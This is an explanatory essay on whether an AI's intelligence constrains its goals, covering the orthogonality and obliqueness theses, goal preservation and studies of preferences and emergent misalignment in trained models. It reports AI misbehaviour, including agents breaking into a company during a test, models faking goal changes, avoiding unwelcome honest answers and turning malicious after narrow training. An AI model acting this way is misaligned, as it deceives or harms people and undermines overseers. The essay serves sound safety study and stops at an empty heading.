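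Dung replies that a machine could understand ethics better than any human and still have no motive to act on it. He thinks a critic of Bostrom has to show that an agent needs certain final goals to acquire certain abilities. Heylighen comes close to claiming this when he says that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. He is probably right that an agent has to care about something to know what is worth learning. But a paperclip maker would care about making paperclips, which would give it good reason to learn about steel, electricity and the people who might interfere with it.

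Even if the essay's premises were all true, a machine that followed them might not be safe for us. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* in which the moral truth is that there should be as much pleasure as possible. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so a perfectly moral machine might turn them into something that produces more. Bostrom considered a compromise in which humans would keep the Milky Way and a hundred billion other galaxies would be used to produce pleasure.

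### Possible and probable

Bostrom's thesis implies that a superintelligent paperclip maker is possible, but not that anyone is likely to build one. Similarly, engineers could build a car that turns only left, but we can't infer from this how many such cars are on the road. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis in a suitably modest form, as the claim that an AI system's great intelligence does not guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare. This is enough to show that developers should not rely on intelligence alone to make a system safe.

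People sometimes confuse the thesis with two bolder claims. The first is that there is a substantial chance that advanced AI will have harmful goals, and the second is that we can infer almost nothing about an agent's goals from its intelligence. Even if the second claim were true and few possible goals were compatible with human survival, a harmful AI would be almost certain only if the goals of AI systems were like a random draw from all possible goals. Developers do not pick goals at random, and most do not want to destroy the world. Bostrom also goes beyond the thesis when he says that it would be easier to create an AI that counts grains of sand than one with human values. That may be true, but it is an engineering claim that needs its own evidence.

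The name may encourage the confusion, since people who work with statistics often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In a small informal poll, 14 of 16 people answered that the thesis implies no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The person who ran the polls cautioned that some people in the first may have taken "no relationship" to mean only that neither thing strictly implies the other. In the second, an early commenter had said that the absence of any statistical relationship was clearly false, which may have put people off that answer.

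Critics of the thesis can make the same mistake. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) reports that current language models agree closely with humans about how to behave, and seldom agree with the machines of science fiction. It presents this as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis, arguing that approaching general intelligence "naturally yields common sense". The results are some evidence about which systems developers are likely to produce with present methods, though a system can give the right answers about ethics without caring about them. The results can't show that intelligence caused the agreement, because these models learned from an enormous amount of human writing. They also don't count against Bostrom's claim, because they don't show that someone trying to build an intelligent machine with a very different goal would fail.

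## Whether growing intelligence changes an agent's ends

Bostrom's thesis leaves open how an agent changes as it becomes more intelligent, so a highly intelligent machine built to make paperclips might stop pursuing that goal after many upgrades. The usual reason for expecting the machine to keep its goal is that it would act to preserve that goal.

### Gandhi's pill

Arbital explains this reason with a story about Gandhi, who does not want anyone to be murdered. Someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people.

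1. Gandhi predicts that if he takes the pill, he will want to kill people and will go on to do it.
2. He judges this prospect by the ends he has now.
3. By those ends it is very bad, so he refuses the pill.

A paperclip maker could reason in the same way about a change that would make it promote human welfare instead. It would predict that the change would lead to fewer paperclips, so it would keep its goal. An end is *reflectively stable* if an agent that could examine and rewrite itself would keep that end. The argument suggests that bad ends can be as stable as good ones.

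One might object that similar reasoning would make every belief permanent. A man who thinks the sky is green would refuse a pill that made him think it blue, because he expects the new belief to be false. But he probably also thinks he might be wrong, and if so, by his own standards he should look up and let what he sees decide. Wanting paperclips gives a machine no similar reason to let an observation decide whether it keeps wanting them. This answer works for paperclips but not for every end. A woman who wants to do whatever is most worth doing, and currently thinks this is medicine, has a reason to let argument and experience change her mind.

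The argument also assumes that the agent's ends are settled. A man who isn't sure what being a good father involves may have no fixed standard for judging a pill that would make him more ambitious for his children. And it assumes that the agent can foresee how the change will affect it. In a version of the story by the philosopher Nick Land, who rejects the orthogonality thesis, the pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he would need the extra intelligence to predict. Land favours taking it. He thinks anyone who reasons about whether to refuse is already trusting thought above everything else.

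That doesn't follow, because people can rely on thinking to serve an end without valuing thinking more than the end. Gandhi can also judge Land's pill by his present ends, as a gamble. Suppose he expects to prevent 10 murders if he refuses it. If he takes it and keeps his values he will prevent 100, and if he loses them he will cause 100. Where p is the probability that he keeps them, the pill is the better choice when

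100p − 100(1 − p) > 10

which means that p has to be above 0.55. He may have little idea what p is, but people often have to guess at such things.

So an agent that wants to keep its ends can have good reason to risk them. The risks also add up. If each upgrade carried a 1 per cent chance of losing the goal, a machine would have about a 37 per cent chance of still having it after a hundred. Arbital's entry reports a related doubt from Paul Christiano. A system that retrains itself has to check that the new version still has the old goal, and it may be able to do this well only for goals about its own sensory data. Ends such as human welfare might then be among the hardest to preserve.

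### Changing an end on purpose

Miller and colleagues describe agents that could foresee such a change perfectly and would make it anyway. In one of their examples, a machine promises to reward a woman called Alice if she cooperates. Suppose her help would let it make 1,000 more paperclips and the reward would use up 100. Once she had helped, the machine would have no reason to give up the 100 clips. Alice can see this, so she doesn't help. But if the machine first rewrites its utility function so that it strongly dislikes breaking its word, and lets her inspect the code, she helps, and the machine ends up 900 clips better off by its original standard. Unlike the man in Kavka's toxin puzzle, who could not give himself a reason to drink the toxin, this machine can give itself a reason to keep its promise.

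The change makes sense only if the agent expects it to serve its old ends, cares how others treat it, and has a utility function that others can at least partly observe. Pretending to change would often serve the old ends even better, so others will look for evidence that is hard to fake.

Like Gandhi, the machine judges the change by its present ends, so its choice doesn't show that he reasons badly. The change serves those ends because other agents respond differently depending on which ends the machine has. Miller and colleagues add that a more intelligent agent will be better at recognising when such a change would help, so its ends will depend partly on its intelligence.

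A series of changes can also leave an agent with goals it would originally have hated. Suppose a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker form an alliance, and each rewrites itself to care equally about both products. A powerful third machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By their shared standard, the extra thumbtacks they would make in peace are worth more than all the paperclips, so they agree. The former paperclip maker has twice accepted a change that looked good at the time, and it now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. It could have prevented this by making itself refuse any later change that was worse by its original goal, but then its ally might have trusted it less.

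### The obliqueness thesis

In 2024 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the obliqueness thesis, which holds that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents' values the same. For instance, social life requires a fairly complex brain, so simple animals seldom have the values of social ones, and an animal that can't do mathematics won't find a proof beautiful. Taylor calls the relation between goals and intelligence oblique because she thinks it lies between two extremes. If they were at right angles, an agent could become more intelligent without any tendency for its goals to change, while if they lay along the same diagonal, all agents would come to share the same goals as they became more intelligent.

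Her thesis is about what is natural or likely, so it mostly doesn't conflict with the weak form of the orthogonality thesis. She takes the strong form to imply that a program for an intelligent agent need only be about as long as a program for its intelligence and a description of its goal combined. She doubts that agents divide so neatly into intelligence and goals.

One of her arguments starts from the premise that no real agent has time to compare every prospect with every other, so agents of modest intelligence will have preferences that violate the axioms of decision theory. More intelligent agents will notice more of these violations and will tend to remove them, since they can cost money. Gustafsson's professor could break the cycle in his preferences by reversing any one of them, so he and an equally intelligent colleague with the same cycle might change their values in different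 ways and end up disagreeing.

Taylor also appeals to logical induction, a mathematical model of a reasoner that assigns probabilities to statements it has not yet proved or disproved. As the reasoner thinks longer, its probabilities change and become more consistent with one another. But two such reasoners could think forever and still assign different probabilities to statements that can be neither proved nor disproved from their axioms. She suggests that values behave similarly. One reader objected that if a goal depends on a statement of this kind, working out how to achieve it is difficult, and the strong form already makes an exception for that. The objection is right about beliefs about means. The model supports Taylor only if thinking also changes an agent's final ends, which the model alone doesn't establish.

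Her argument from *ontology shifts* comes closer to doing so. An ontology shift is a change in the basic categories an agent uses to describe the world, and therefore to state its ends. Miller and colleagues mention a machine that wants as many souls as possible to go to heaven and then concludes that there is no heaven. An online post, *which values are stable under ontology*, considers someone who values faith in God but no longer believes that God exists. Perhaps he valued the faith itself and will refuse to reconsider. Perhaps he valued the sense of purpose that came with it and can now look for that directly. Or perhaps he really cared about something else, such as having an accurate picture of reality.

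Such a person can't simply derive his new ends from his old ones. Taylor compares the problem to discovering that a house has more rooms than one thought, connected in different ways. If a new theory only added detail to the old one, it would be easy to find each old category in it. But new theories in physics have usually contradicted the old ones as well, so the old categories have to be distorted to fit. One could choose the translation that distorts them least, but that requires a way to measure distortion, and Taylor suspects that choosing a measure is more like having a preference than discovering a fact. Wei Dai thinks there might still be a general method for translating values from one set of categories to another. Nobody has found one, but he doesn't consider that strong evidence that none exists.

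An ontology shift damages some ends more than others. People could still aim to make paperclips after physicists replaced Newton's theory, because bent wire is a recognisable pattern on either theory. The damage is much greater when an end refers to nothing. *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) argues that some utility functions don't map coherently onto the physics of our universe, so a mind with one of them could not achieve its aims. That excludes some goals, but making paperclips isn't obviously one of them.

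Taylor's third argument is that a more intelligent agent will notice symmetries that matter to its values. Someone who would pay the same amount to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000 may realise that the extra birds are just like the ones she already wants to save, and decide to pay more. Such reflection has changed people's ends, but it works because people already want to treat similar cases similarly, or can't bear to find that they haven't. Without such motives, a paperclip maker could understand that staples resemble paperclips in nearly every respect and still see no reason to want them.

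### Trading beliefs against utilities

Taylor's remaining argument is that an agent's behaviour never fully settles which of its states are beliefs and which are values. Suppose a farmer has to choose between barley and maize, and thinks a wet summer and a dry one equally likely. Her utilities are in the upper half of the table. In the lower half, the probability of a wet summer is 2/3 and that of a dry one is 1/3, and all the utilities for a wet summer are halved.

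| | Wet summer | Dry summer | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability** | 1/2 | 1/2 | |
| Barley | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Maize | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| **Probability** | 2/3 | 1/3 | |
| Barley | 3 | 2 | 8/3 |
| Maize | 1 | 8 | 10/3 |

She plants maize in both cases. In fact every choice stays the same, because each product of a probability and a utility is two-thirds of what it was, and so each expected utility is too:

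2/3 × U₁/2 + 1/3 × U₂ = 2/3 × (1/2 × U₁ + 1/2 × U₂)

Even her betting doesn't separate what she believes from what she cares about. If she is willing to bet at even odds on a wet summer, she may think it has an even chance, or she may think it more likely but care half as much about money won in a wet summer as in a dry one.

The trade works only if utilities can depend on which world the agent is in. In the upper half of the table, maize in a wet summer and barley in a dry one are equally good, perhaps because she would earn the same from them. In the lower half, the same earnings are worth only half as much if it rains. We can rule out the second description by insisting that money is worth the same to her in any weather, but that is an assumption about her values.

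This freedom does not appear in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. As *probability is real and value is complex* points out, the theorem takes probabilities as given, so a gamble with a stated chance of one half has that chance. The post favors a theory in which an agent has preferences only about events as she now believes them to be. In that theory, different combinations of probabilities and utilities can represent the same preferences.

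But for an ideal reasoner, the trade does not show that learning changes values. If the farmer hears a forecast of rain, the probabilities change in both descriptions while the utilities stay the same, and the two descriptions still agree about what she should plant. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* separates an agent's probabilities, which change with sensory information, from her intrinsic utilities, which express what she ultimately cares about. On this model, many apparent changes of value are only changes of belief, as when the woman with the sick sister stopped wanting to give penicillin.

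The trade matters more for agents that change their minds just by thinking. Suppose the farmer hears nothing new but thinks harder about the weather, and afterwards chooses as if a wet summer had become twice as likely as a dry one. We could say that she revised her probabilities, or that she kept them and came to care twice as much about wet summers. She has heard no forecast that would give us a reason to prefer the first account. Taylor doubts that the strong form of the orthogonality thesis could be true under every such way of dividing an agent into beliefs and values.

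Taylor finds the same ambiguity in Yudkowsky's example of the alien who pays for paperclips, which replaces an odd final desire for paperclips with an odd belief about what they will bring. She suggests placing the payment in the far future, or even in another universe, so that the belief works more like a final end. Clever people would then keep revising their views about which aliens were likely to pay and for what, and their "end" would shift too. But this supports her conclusion only for ends that resemble such a belief. If an engineer writes a goal into one part of a program and a model of the world into another, we have a reason besides the program's behaviour to call the first part its goal.

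Taylor guesses that the angle between intelligence and values is about 3 degrees, though she admits it is unclear what question this answers. One of her readers guessed 60. Wei Dai replied that the angle hardly affects what people should do. As long as superintelligent machines can end up with different values, and only some of those are values we could recognise as ours or as what ours should be, which ones they have matters as much as before. Taylor answered that it matters less, because people will have less influence, and only over some translation of their values. She would rather attend to modest increases in intelligence than try to settle the distant future. Wei Dai has the better argument about what is at stake, because even a slight influence is worth using if it could help avoid a disaster. Taylor could still be right that growing intelligence will put some of the outcomes we hoped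 for out of reach.

### Whether competition favours intelligence

Land thinks intelligence carries every agent in the same direction. He thinks the only final ends that matter are Omohundro's "basic drives", such as self-preservation, efficiency and acquiring resources, which are supposed to be means to other ends. In his view, nature produces final ends only by exaggerating means. He considers improving intelligence the greatest of these drives, and expects an agent that cares only about that to defeat any agent that has to serve some other goal.

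The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, from 2026, makes a more careful case for this. It accepts that a clever paperclip maker could exist and that intelligent machines need not be kind. Its argument is about which agents would last:

1. To pursue paperclips through one scientific revolution after another, an agent has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip. It also has to reject changes that would make its motives more adaptable.
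2. An agent that values intelligence for its own sake avoids this cost.
3. Where agents compete, even a small saving is an advantage.
4. So the agents that survive will tend to value intelligence itself.

The main difficulty for this argument is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final ends have reason to seek many of the same means. We can guess that a stranger values health and wealth without knowing what he wants them for. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* describes convergence on power as a "default tendency" of instrumentally rational agents with most possible final goals, though not necessarily all. An agent whose final goal is to make paperclips will study physics now if it understands that physics will help it make more of them later. As Arbital's entry notes, anyone who thinks this agent would fall behind for lack of curiosity has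 noticed a better way to make paperclips, and a sufficiently intelligent machine would notice it too. Competition rewards what agents do, so it can't favour an agent that loves physics over one that studies it only as a means when both do the same research.

The 2026 essay replies that an interest in physics for the sake of paperclips might not last through many revolutions in an agent's thinking. The remaining disadvantage of wanting paperclips is the effort of keeping track of them, which may be tiny. A machine that expected a long struggle could put off making paperclips until it was over, and until then it would only have to remember what they were. If its resources grew by 0.99 per cent a year and those of an initially equal rival grew by 1 per cent, the rival would take about 7,000 years to become twice as large. The difference might matter over that long, but either machine could easily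 win or lose for another reason first. An agent that wanted to be more intelligent would also have to work out what that meant each time its picture of the world changed, since "intelligence" doesn't appear in fundamental physics any more than "paperclip" does.

The essay offers human history as evidence. An urge to explore the next valley has led people to map the faint radiation left over from the early universe, and a desire for status has led them to build rockets and develop abstract mathematics. This suggests that ends grow broader as people learn more. But they have grown in many directions, and the essay also mentions people who ruin their lives over chess.

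It is also unclear whether competition would select for intelligence as an end. Miller and colleagues imagine a universe crowded with equally advanced machines, where any machine slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies. They expect the survivors to give up nearly all their original ends unless they can agree to limit the competition. The new ends would be whichever ones best secure survival, largely by making other machines cooperate or back down. There might be no single best set of ends, because an aggressive machine does well against passive ones, but two aggressive machines waste resources fighting each other. A stable population could therefore contain both kinds.

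A single dominant agent would escape this pressure, and the 2026 essay calls this possibility the real crux. It answers that a ruler of the universe could never stop thinking, because it would have to watch for new threats, repair itself and police its own descendants. All that requires intelligence, but the ruler could want intelligence only as a means to its paperclips. The descendants are a better objection, since they might vary and compete among themselves. A body faces the same problem with its own cells and relies on an immune system to suppress the ones whose growth harms it. Immune systems sometimes fail, but a planner that understood the danger could put a great deal of effort into building a good defence of this kind.

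A reader of the essay raised the case of ants, which have been enormously successful without much intelligence because they fit their surroundings so well. If small programs could copy themselves using few resources and pick up useful tricks from one another, vast numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might outcompete a few brilliant ones. The author replied that ants are not competing with us to rule the universe, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. That may be true, but natural selection favours whatever keeps leaving copies of itself, whether or not it rules anything, and ants have done that alongside far more intelligent animals. The selection argument therefore needs an environment that favours intelligence over speed, numbers or low resource use. The author names findings that would count against the argument, such as rigid agents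 with narrow goals regularly beating agents that pursue intelligence.

### The search for what is relevant

Heylighen argues that an agent could not be very intelligent in the first place if its values were separate from its intelligence. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, which gives

30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer using a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. No computer could score all of these by a utility function and choose the best. Researchers call the difficulty of finding what matters among so many possibilities the *frame problem*.

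Organisms avoid it, Heylighen says, because their values act as filters. An animal in a forest notices a cracking twig without first building a neutral description of the forest and working out which parts are dangerous. People have many such filters, which often conflict, and he thinks this makes them adaptable, because a fear that was outweighed a moment ago can guide behavior when the situation changes. A machine with one overriding goal, he argues, would have no such filters and couldn't tell what was relevant. Heylighen also uses this argument against instrumental convergence. A paperclip maker that tried to remove every possible obstacle would have to list them all, from termites and tree roots to sunspots, and then consider how its remedies might interact, since replacing wood with metal, for example, would stop termites but allow rust.

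He is right that no agent could search every possibility, so any real agent needs a way to ignore most of them. But the filter doesn't have to contain the values of humans or other organisms. Chess programs beat the best human players by examining a minute fraction of the possible sequences and estimating how promising each position is. Programs can also play a variant in which the aim is to lose all one's pieces, using different estimates and still without searching every sequence. So the frame problem shows that a filter has to suit the agent's goal, not that only certain goals can have filters. Nor would a paperclip maker have to remove every obstacle. A copper-mining company deals with floods, strikes and broken drills as they become likely, without a complete list of what could go wrong.

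Under Heylighen's argument, therefore, a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal, but it could not search without a filter. The need for filters could still make some goals harder to build in than others. A system that learns from human writing gets filters that reflect what people care about, so a developer who wanted to give it a very strange goal might have to train part of the filter from scratch. If that took much extra work, it would count against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. But filters for many different goals mostly have to pick out the same facts about cause and effect, just as a doctor and a poisoner pay attention to much the same facts about the liver.

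## What ends trained AI systems acquire

Someone wrote the paperclip maker's goal into it, but developers of today's AI systems usually choose data and a training procedure instead. The procedure adjusts a vast set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how the system responds. If the system acquires ends of its own, they come from these adjustments and may not be the ones its developers intended.

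### Prediction, then reward

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to predict text. It reads a passage and gives a probability to each word that might come next. If p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, its error is

loss = −ln p

A model that gives the right word a probability of 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3, and one that gives it 0.5 has a loss of about 0.7. After each prediction, the training procedure changes the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over an enormous amount of human writing.

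A model can predict text without wanting anything, but it predicts better if it can work out who is writing or speaking. For example, a character who has lied twice in a story will probably lie again. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses *persona* to mean the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Several researchers have suggested that models learn to simulate the personas in their training text because this makes the text easier to predict. If so, the first stage of training gives a model the ability to imitate many different people rather than one set of ends.

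In the second stage, developers turn the model into an assistant. They train it on examples of good answers, and then let it produce answers of its own and reinforce those that score well. In the simplest form of this *reinforcement learning*, each answer changes the parameters by

change = step size × reward × (direction that makes the answer more likely)

The training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the model's parameters. The model itself need not represent the reward, just as an animal can spit out a bitter berry without any concept of fitness. Training strengthens whatever disposition produced the rewarded answer, which could be a wish to help, a habit of agreeing with people or a desire for reward.

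### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the gap between what an agent is rewarded for and the goal it acquires, using a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In every training level the coin was at the far right. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the trained agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

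Nothing in its training distinguished wanting the coin from wanting to go right. Suppose an observer tries to infer the agent's goal G from its behaviour B. By Bayes' rule,

P(G | B) ∝ P(B | G) × P(G)

On the training levels, both goals lead to the same behaviour, so P(B | G) is the same for each. Watching more of these levels therefore gives the observer no evidence about which goal the agent has. The reward didn't distinguish the goals either, since both earned 10 on every level. Langosco and colleagues suggest that in such cases an agent will tend to learn whichever goal is easier to learn, for example because it depends on simpler features.

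Moving the coin gives the observer more evidence about the agent's goal, but it doesn't rule out every alternative. The agent might have been looking for the tall wall at the end of the level, so the researchers ran further tests, which favoured "move right". They also found that two parts of the agent had learned different things, so even this small system had no single goal. The part that chose its moves had learned to go right, while the part that estimated future reward had learned to value a location.

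In another game, the agent used keys to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. There were twice as many chests as keys during training, so keys were always worth having. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although it had no use for the extra ones. This is enough to say that the agent had a drive to collect keys, which had originally been useful only as a means to open chests. Whether it had a final end is less clear, because it was a fairly simple network that turned images of the screen into moves, and it may not have represented keys as worth having.

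The agent's mistake in CoinRun was easy to prevent. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough. But developers can only vary the features they think of. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time, although nothing in its training had settled whether colour or shape mattered.

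A system might also come to pursue something about how it is scored. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that when OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test, their main motive seemed to be an interest in how the test was scored. That interest could be a final end, a means to a higher score or a habit that was rewarded in training, and we can't tell which from the break-in alone.

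### Choosing between two outcomes

Researchers can ask a language model what it prefers, which they couldn't do with the agent in CoinRun. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question in both orders, to allow for any tendency to favour the first option. They then fitted a utility function in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average:

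P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

The utility functions predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, like the one in the professor's preferences about academic posts. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of answers to three pairwise comparisons are cyclic. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility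 option more than 60 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense. Their results are evidence against the answers being random. But transitive preferences can rank outcomes in any order, and transitivity doesn't show why a model gives the answers it does. Consistent answers could also come from playing a role, as when an actor who plays a miser well answers questions about money.

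The researchers found that larger models had more similar utilities, and suggested that this was because the models had learned from much the same text. That fits Heylighen's claim that language models absorb human values from what people write. But few people would endorse all the results. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

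Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubt that such answers reveal stable preferences. They asked five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, changing only the order of the answer options or whether the model replied with a number or in words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between people's responses in different countries. They also had models compare 600 pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist or collectivist. For some kinds of letter, the ratings changed a great deal when the model had to give its reasons first.

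The researchers then returned to GPT-4o's choices about lives in 11 countries. The model preferred some countries to others when it had to favour one, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. But when it could also answer "no preference", it did so every time.

A forced choice can make a slight tendency look like a ranking of values. The shoppers who favoured the middle rows of identical products, for example, didn't necessarily value those packets more. But a tendency that only breaks ties should give way when one option would save more lives, and the rate of ten to one suggests that GPT-4o's tendency did not. "No preference" isn't a sure guide to GPT-4o's dispositions either, because a model that had learned to avoid offensive answers would probably choose it whether or not it was inclined to favour some countries. Neither study gave GPT-4o any power over people's lives.

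The two sets of results are compatible, because a model can be consistent in some respects and not in others. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, distinguish coherence about the economic content of a choice from the ability to ignore economically irrelevant features. The models they tested did better at the first than at the second, and all were averse to risk. When a model's answer changes with the order of the options, habit is a much simpler explanation than a preference about order. One could defend the model as Maurice defended his holidays, by saying that an option listed first is a different option from the same one listed second, but there is no sign that this difference matters to a model.

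### Choices that come with work

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models do the tasks they chose, because people often say they would choose one thing and then choose another. In one experiment, models chose between doing a task a certain number of times and doing it twice as many times. Some tasks were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, while others were creative, such as writing metaphors. When tedious and creative tasks had the same length of output, the models were usually more likely to choose fewer repetitions of the tedious ones. The difference was larger in more capable models.

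In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora. The researchers wrote the rest to elicit what models write when given a free choice, which is mostly contemplative essays on subjects such as memory and attention. Nearly every model preferred these to every kind of Quora question. Models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The effect was 310 Elo points, which means that models would reject such a question about 86 per cent of the time when the alternative was otherwise similar.

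The more capable models again had fewer cycles in their choices between questions, with a correlation of −0.67. The evidence was weaker in a third experiment, which used tasks from different occupations. When the researchers left out models that strongly favoured one position on the list, the correlation was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. They also stopped each model soon after it began its chosen task, though it had no way of knowing they would.

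The researchers call many of these preferences *emergent*, meaning that the aims of training don't easily explain them. Developers have little reason to want an assistant that avoids tedious work, since many customers would like it to do that work. But a preference that nobody intended can still have a systematic cause. Human writing is an obvious candidate, because people complain about tedious tasks more than creative ones. The researchers couldn't test this because they had no access to versions of the models from before the second stage of training.

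Developers also measure such preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* notes that Anthropic's published reports on Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos cover the models' choices between tasks, but compare the tasks on only five dimensions, such as how difficult, urgent or harmful they are.

If a model wanted the outcomes it chose, we might expect it to work harder to bring them about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They fitted utilities to the models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies, and these utilities predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of choices not used in the fitting. But offering a model an outcome it ranked highly did not reliably improve its work. This raises some doubt about how much the models wanted those outcomes, though they might already have been doing their best or might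 not have believed the offers.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences inferred from models' answers with their choices in games, using only the last round of each game, when there are no later moves to plan for. The inferred preferences were least reliable for predicting how much money a model would obtain for itself. For the other player's payoff and for the environment, the size of the error varied by game and model.

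A mismatch of this kind might come from a model's beliefs rather than its preferences. The example of the farmer choosing between barley and maize showed that the same choices can fit different combinations of beliefs and preferences. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin and colleagues (2026) deal with this by asking a model for its beliefs separately and then estimating its utilities. That helps only if the beliefs it reports are the ones that guide its choices. They accept that their method describes what a model does, not the internal mechanism behind it.

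### Insecure code and villains

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that a small change to a model's training could alter its behaviour in many unrelated situations. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, which the researchers called *emergent misalignment*. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that insecure code alone was not enough to produce the effect, because it didn't occur when the request said the code was for educational purposes. It didn't occur with secure code either.

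*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result at OpenAI after training on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad advice about cars suggested a bank robbery to someone who needed money quickly. Training on correct advice had no such effect. The researchers also rewarded another model, o3-mini, for giving wrong answers, without showing it any examples, and it too gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Since a reward is only a number, it carries very little information about what kind of character to become, and the researchers concluded that training may have drawn on something already in the model.

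They explain the effect by the personas that a model learns from human writing. A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that the model's answers come from a careful helper with a probability of 99 per cent and from a malicious character with a probability of 1 per cent. The helper leaves a security flaw in 1 program in 100, and the malicious character in 90. After one flawed program, the odds that the malicious character wrote it are

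(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.91

which is a probability of about 48 per cent. After a second flawed program it is nearly 99 per cent. The malicious character also gives malicious advice about money and marriage, so the model's answers to those questions change too. If the user has asked for insecure code to use in a class, both characters would write it, and the probabilities stay as they were.

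Training could have a similar effect to this calculation without carrying it out. Making a malicious persona more active raises the probability of the wrong answers in the training data, which reduces the loss.

The OpenAI researchers looked for such personas inside GPT-4o using a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate patterns, some of which people can interpret. Out of 2.1 million patterns, they identified the ten with the strongest influence on misaligned answers. The strongest of these was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned versions reduced them. These interventions provide better evidence about causes than observing behaviour alone.

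Other researchers have traced these personas back to the first stage of training. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues studied four other models and raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62 per cent by strengthening a single pattern. They searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with the patterns responsible, and found stories about villains and domination. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), patterns for particular traits form early in the first stage and can still influence the finished assistant. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained models only on stories about human characters, and found that the assistant took on traits of characters it resembled.

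These results suggest that a model's dispositions come in clusters. In the penicillin example, one could change the utility of the sister's survival and leave every other utility as it was. But training a model to write one kind of answer may also change the kind of character it writes as, and therefore its answers to many other questions. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes character as a hidden variable that governs behaviour across tasks, so that a small set of examples can have broad and lasting effects.

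Good dispositions seem to cluster as well. The OpenAI researchers took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, which almost entirely removed its malicious answers to other questions. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well. But the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so the dispositions in a cluster can change by different amounts.

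The ends that trained models acquire do not all belong on a single scale from good to evil. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. A model trained to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive but not broadly malicious. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also reports that narrow training affects a model's answers to some questions much more than others, and that the model's internal activity before that training partly predicts which ones.

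The experiments show that some combinations of dispositions are more likely than others when developers train a model on human writing. They do not show that an agent with one disposition in these clusters must have the others in the same cluster, since plenty of kind people write insecure code.

### Whose ends they are

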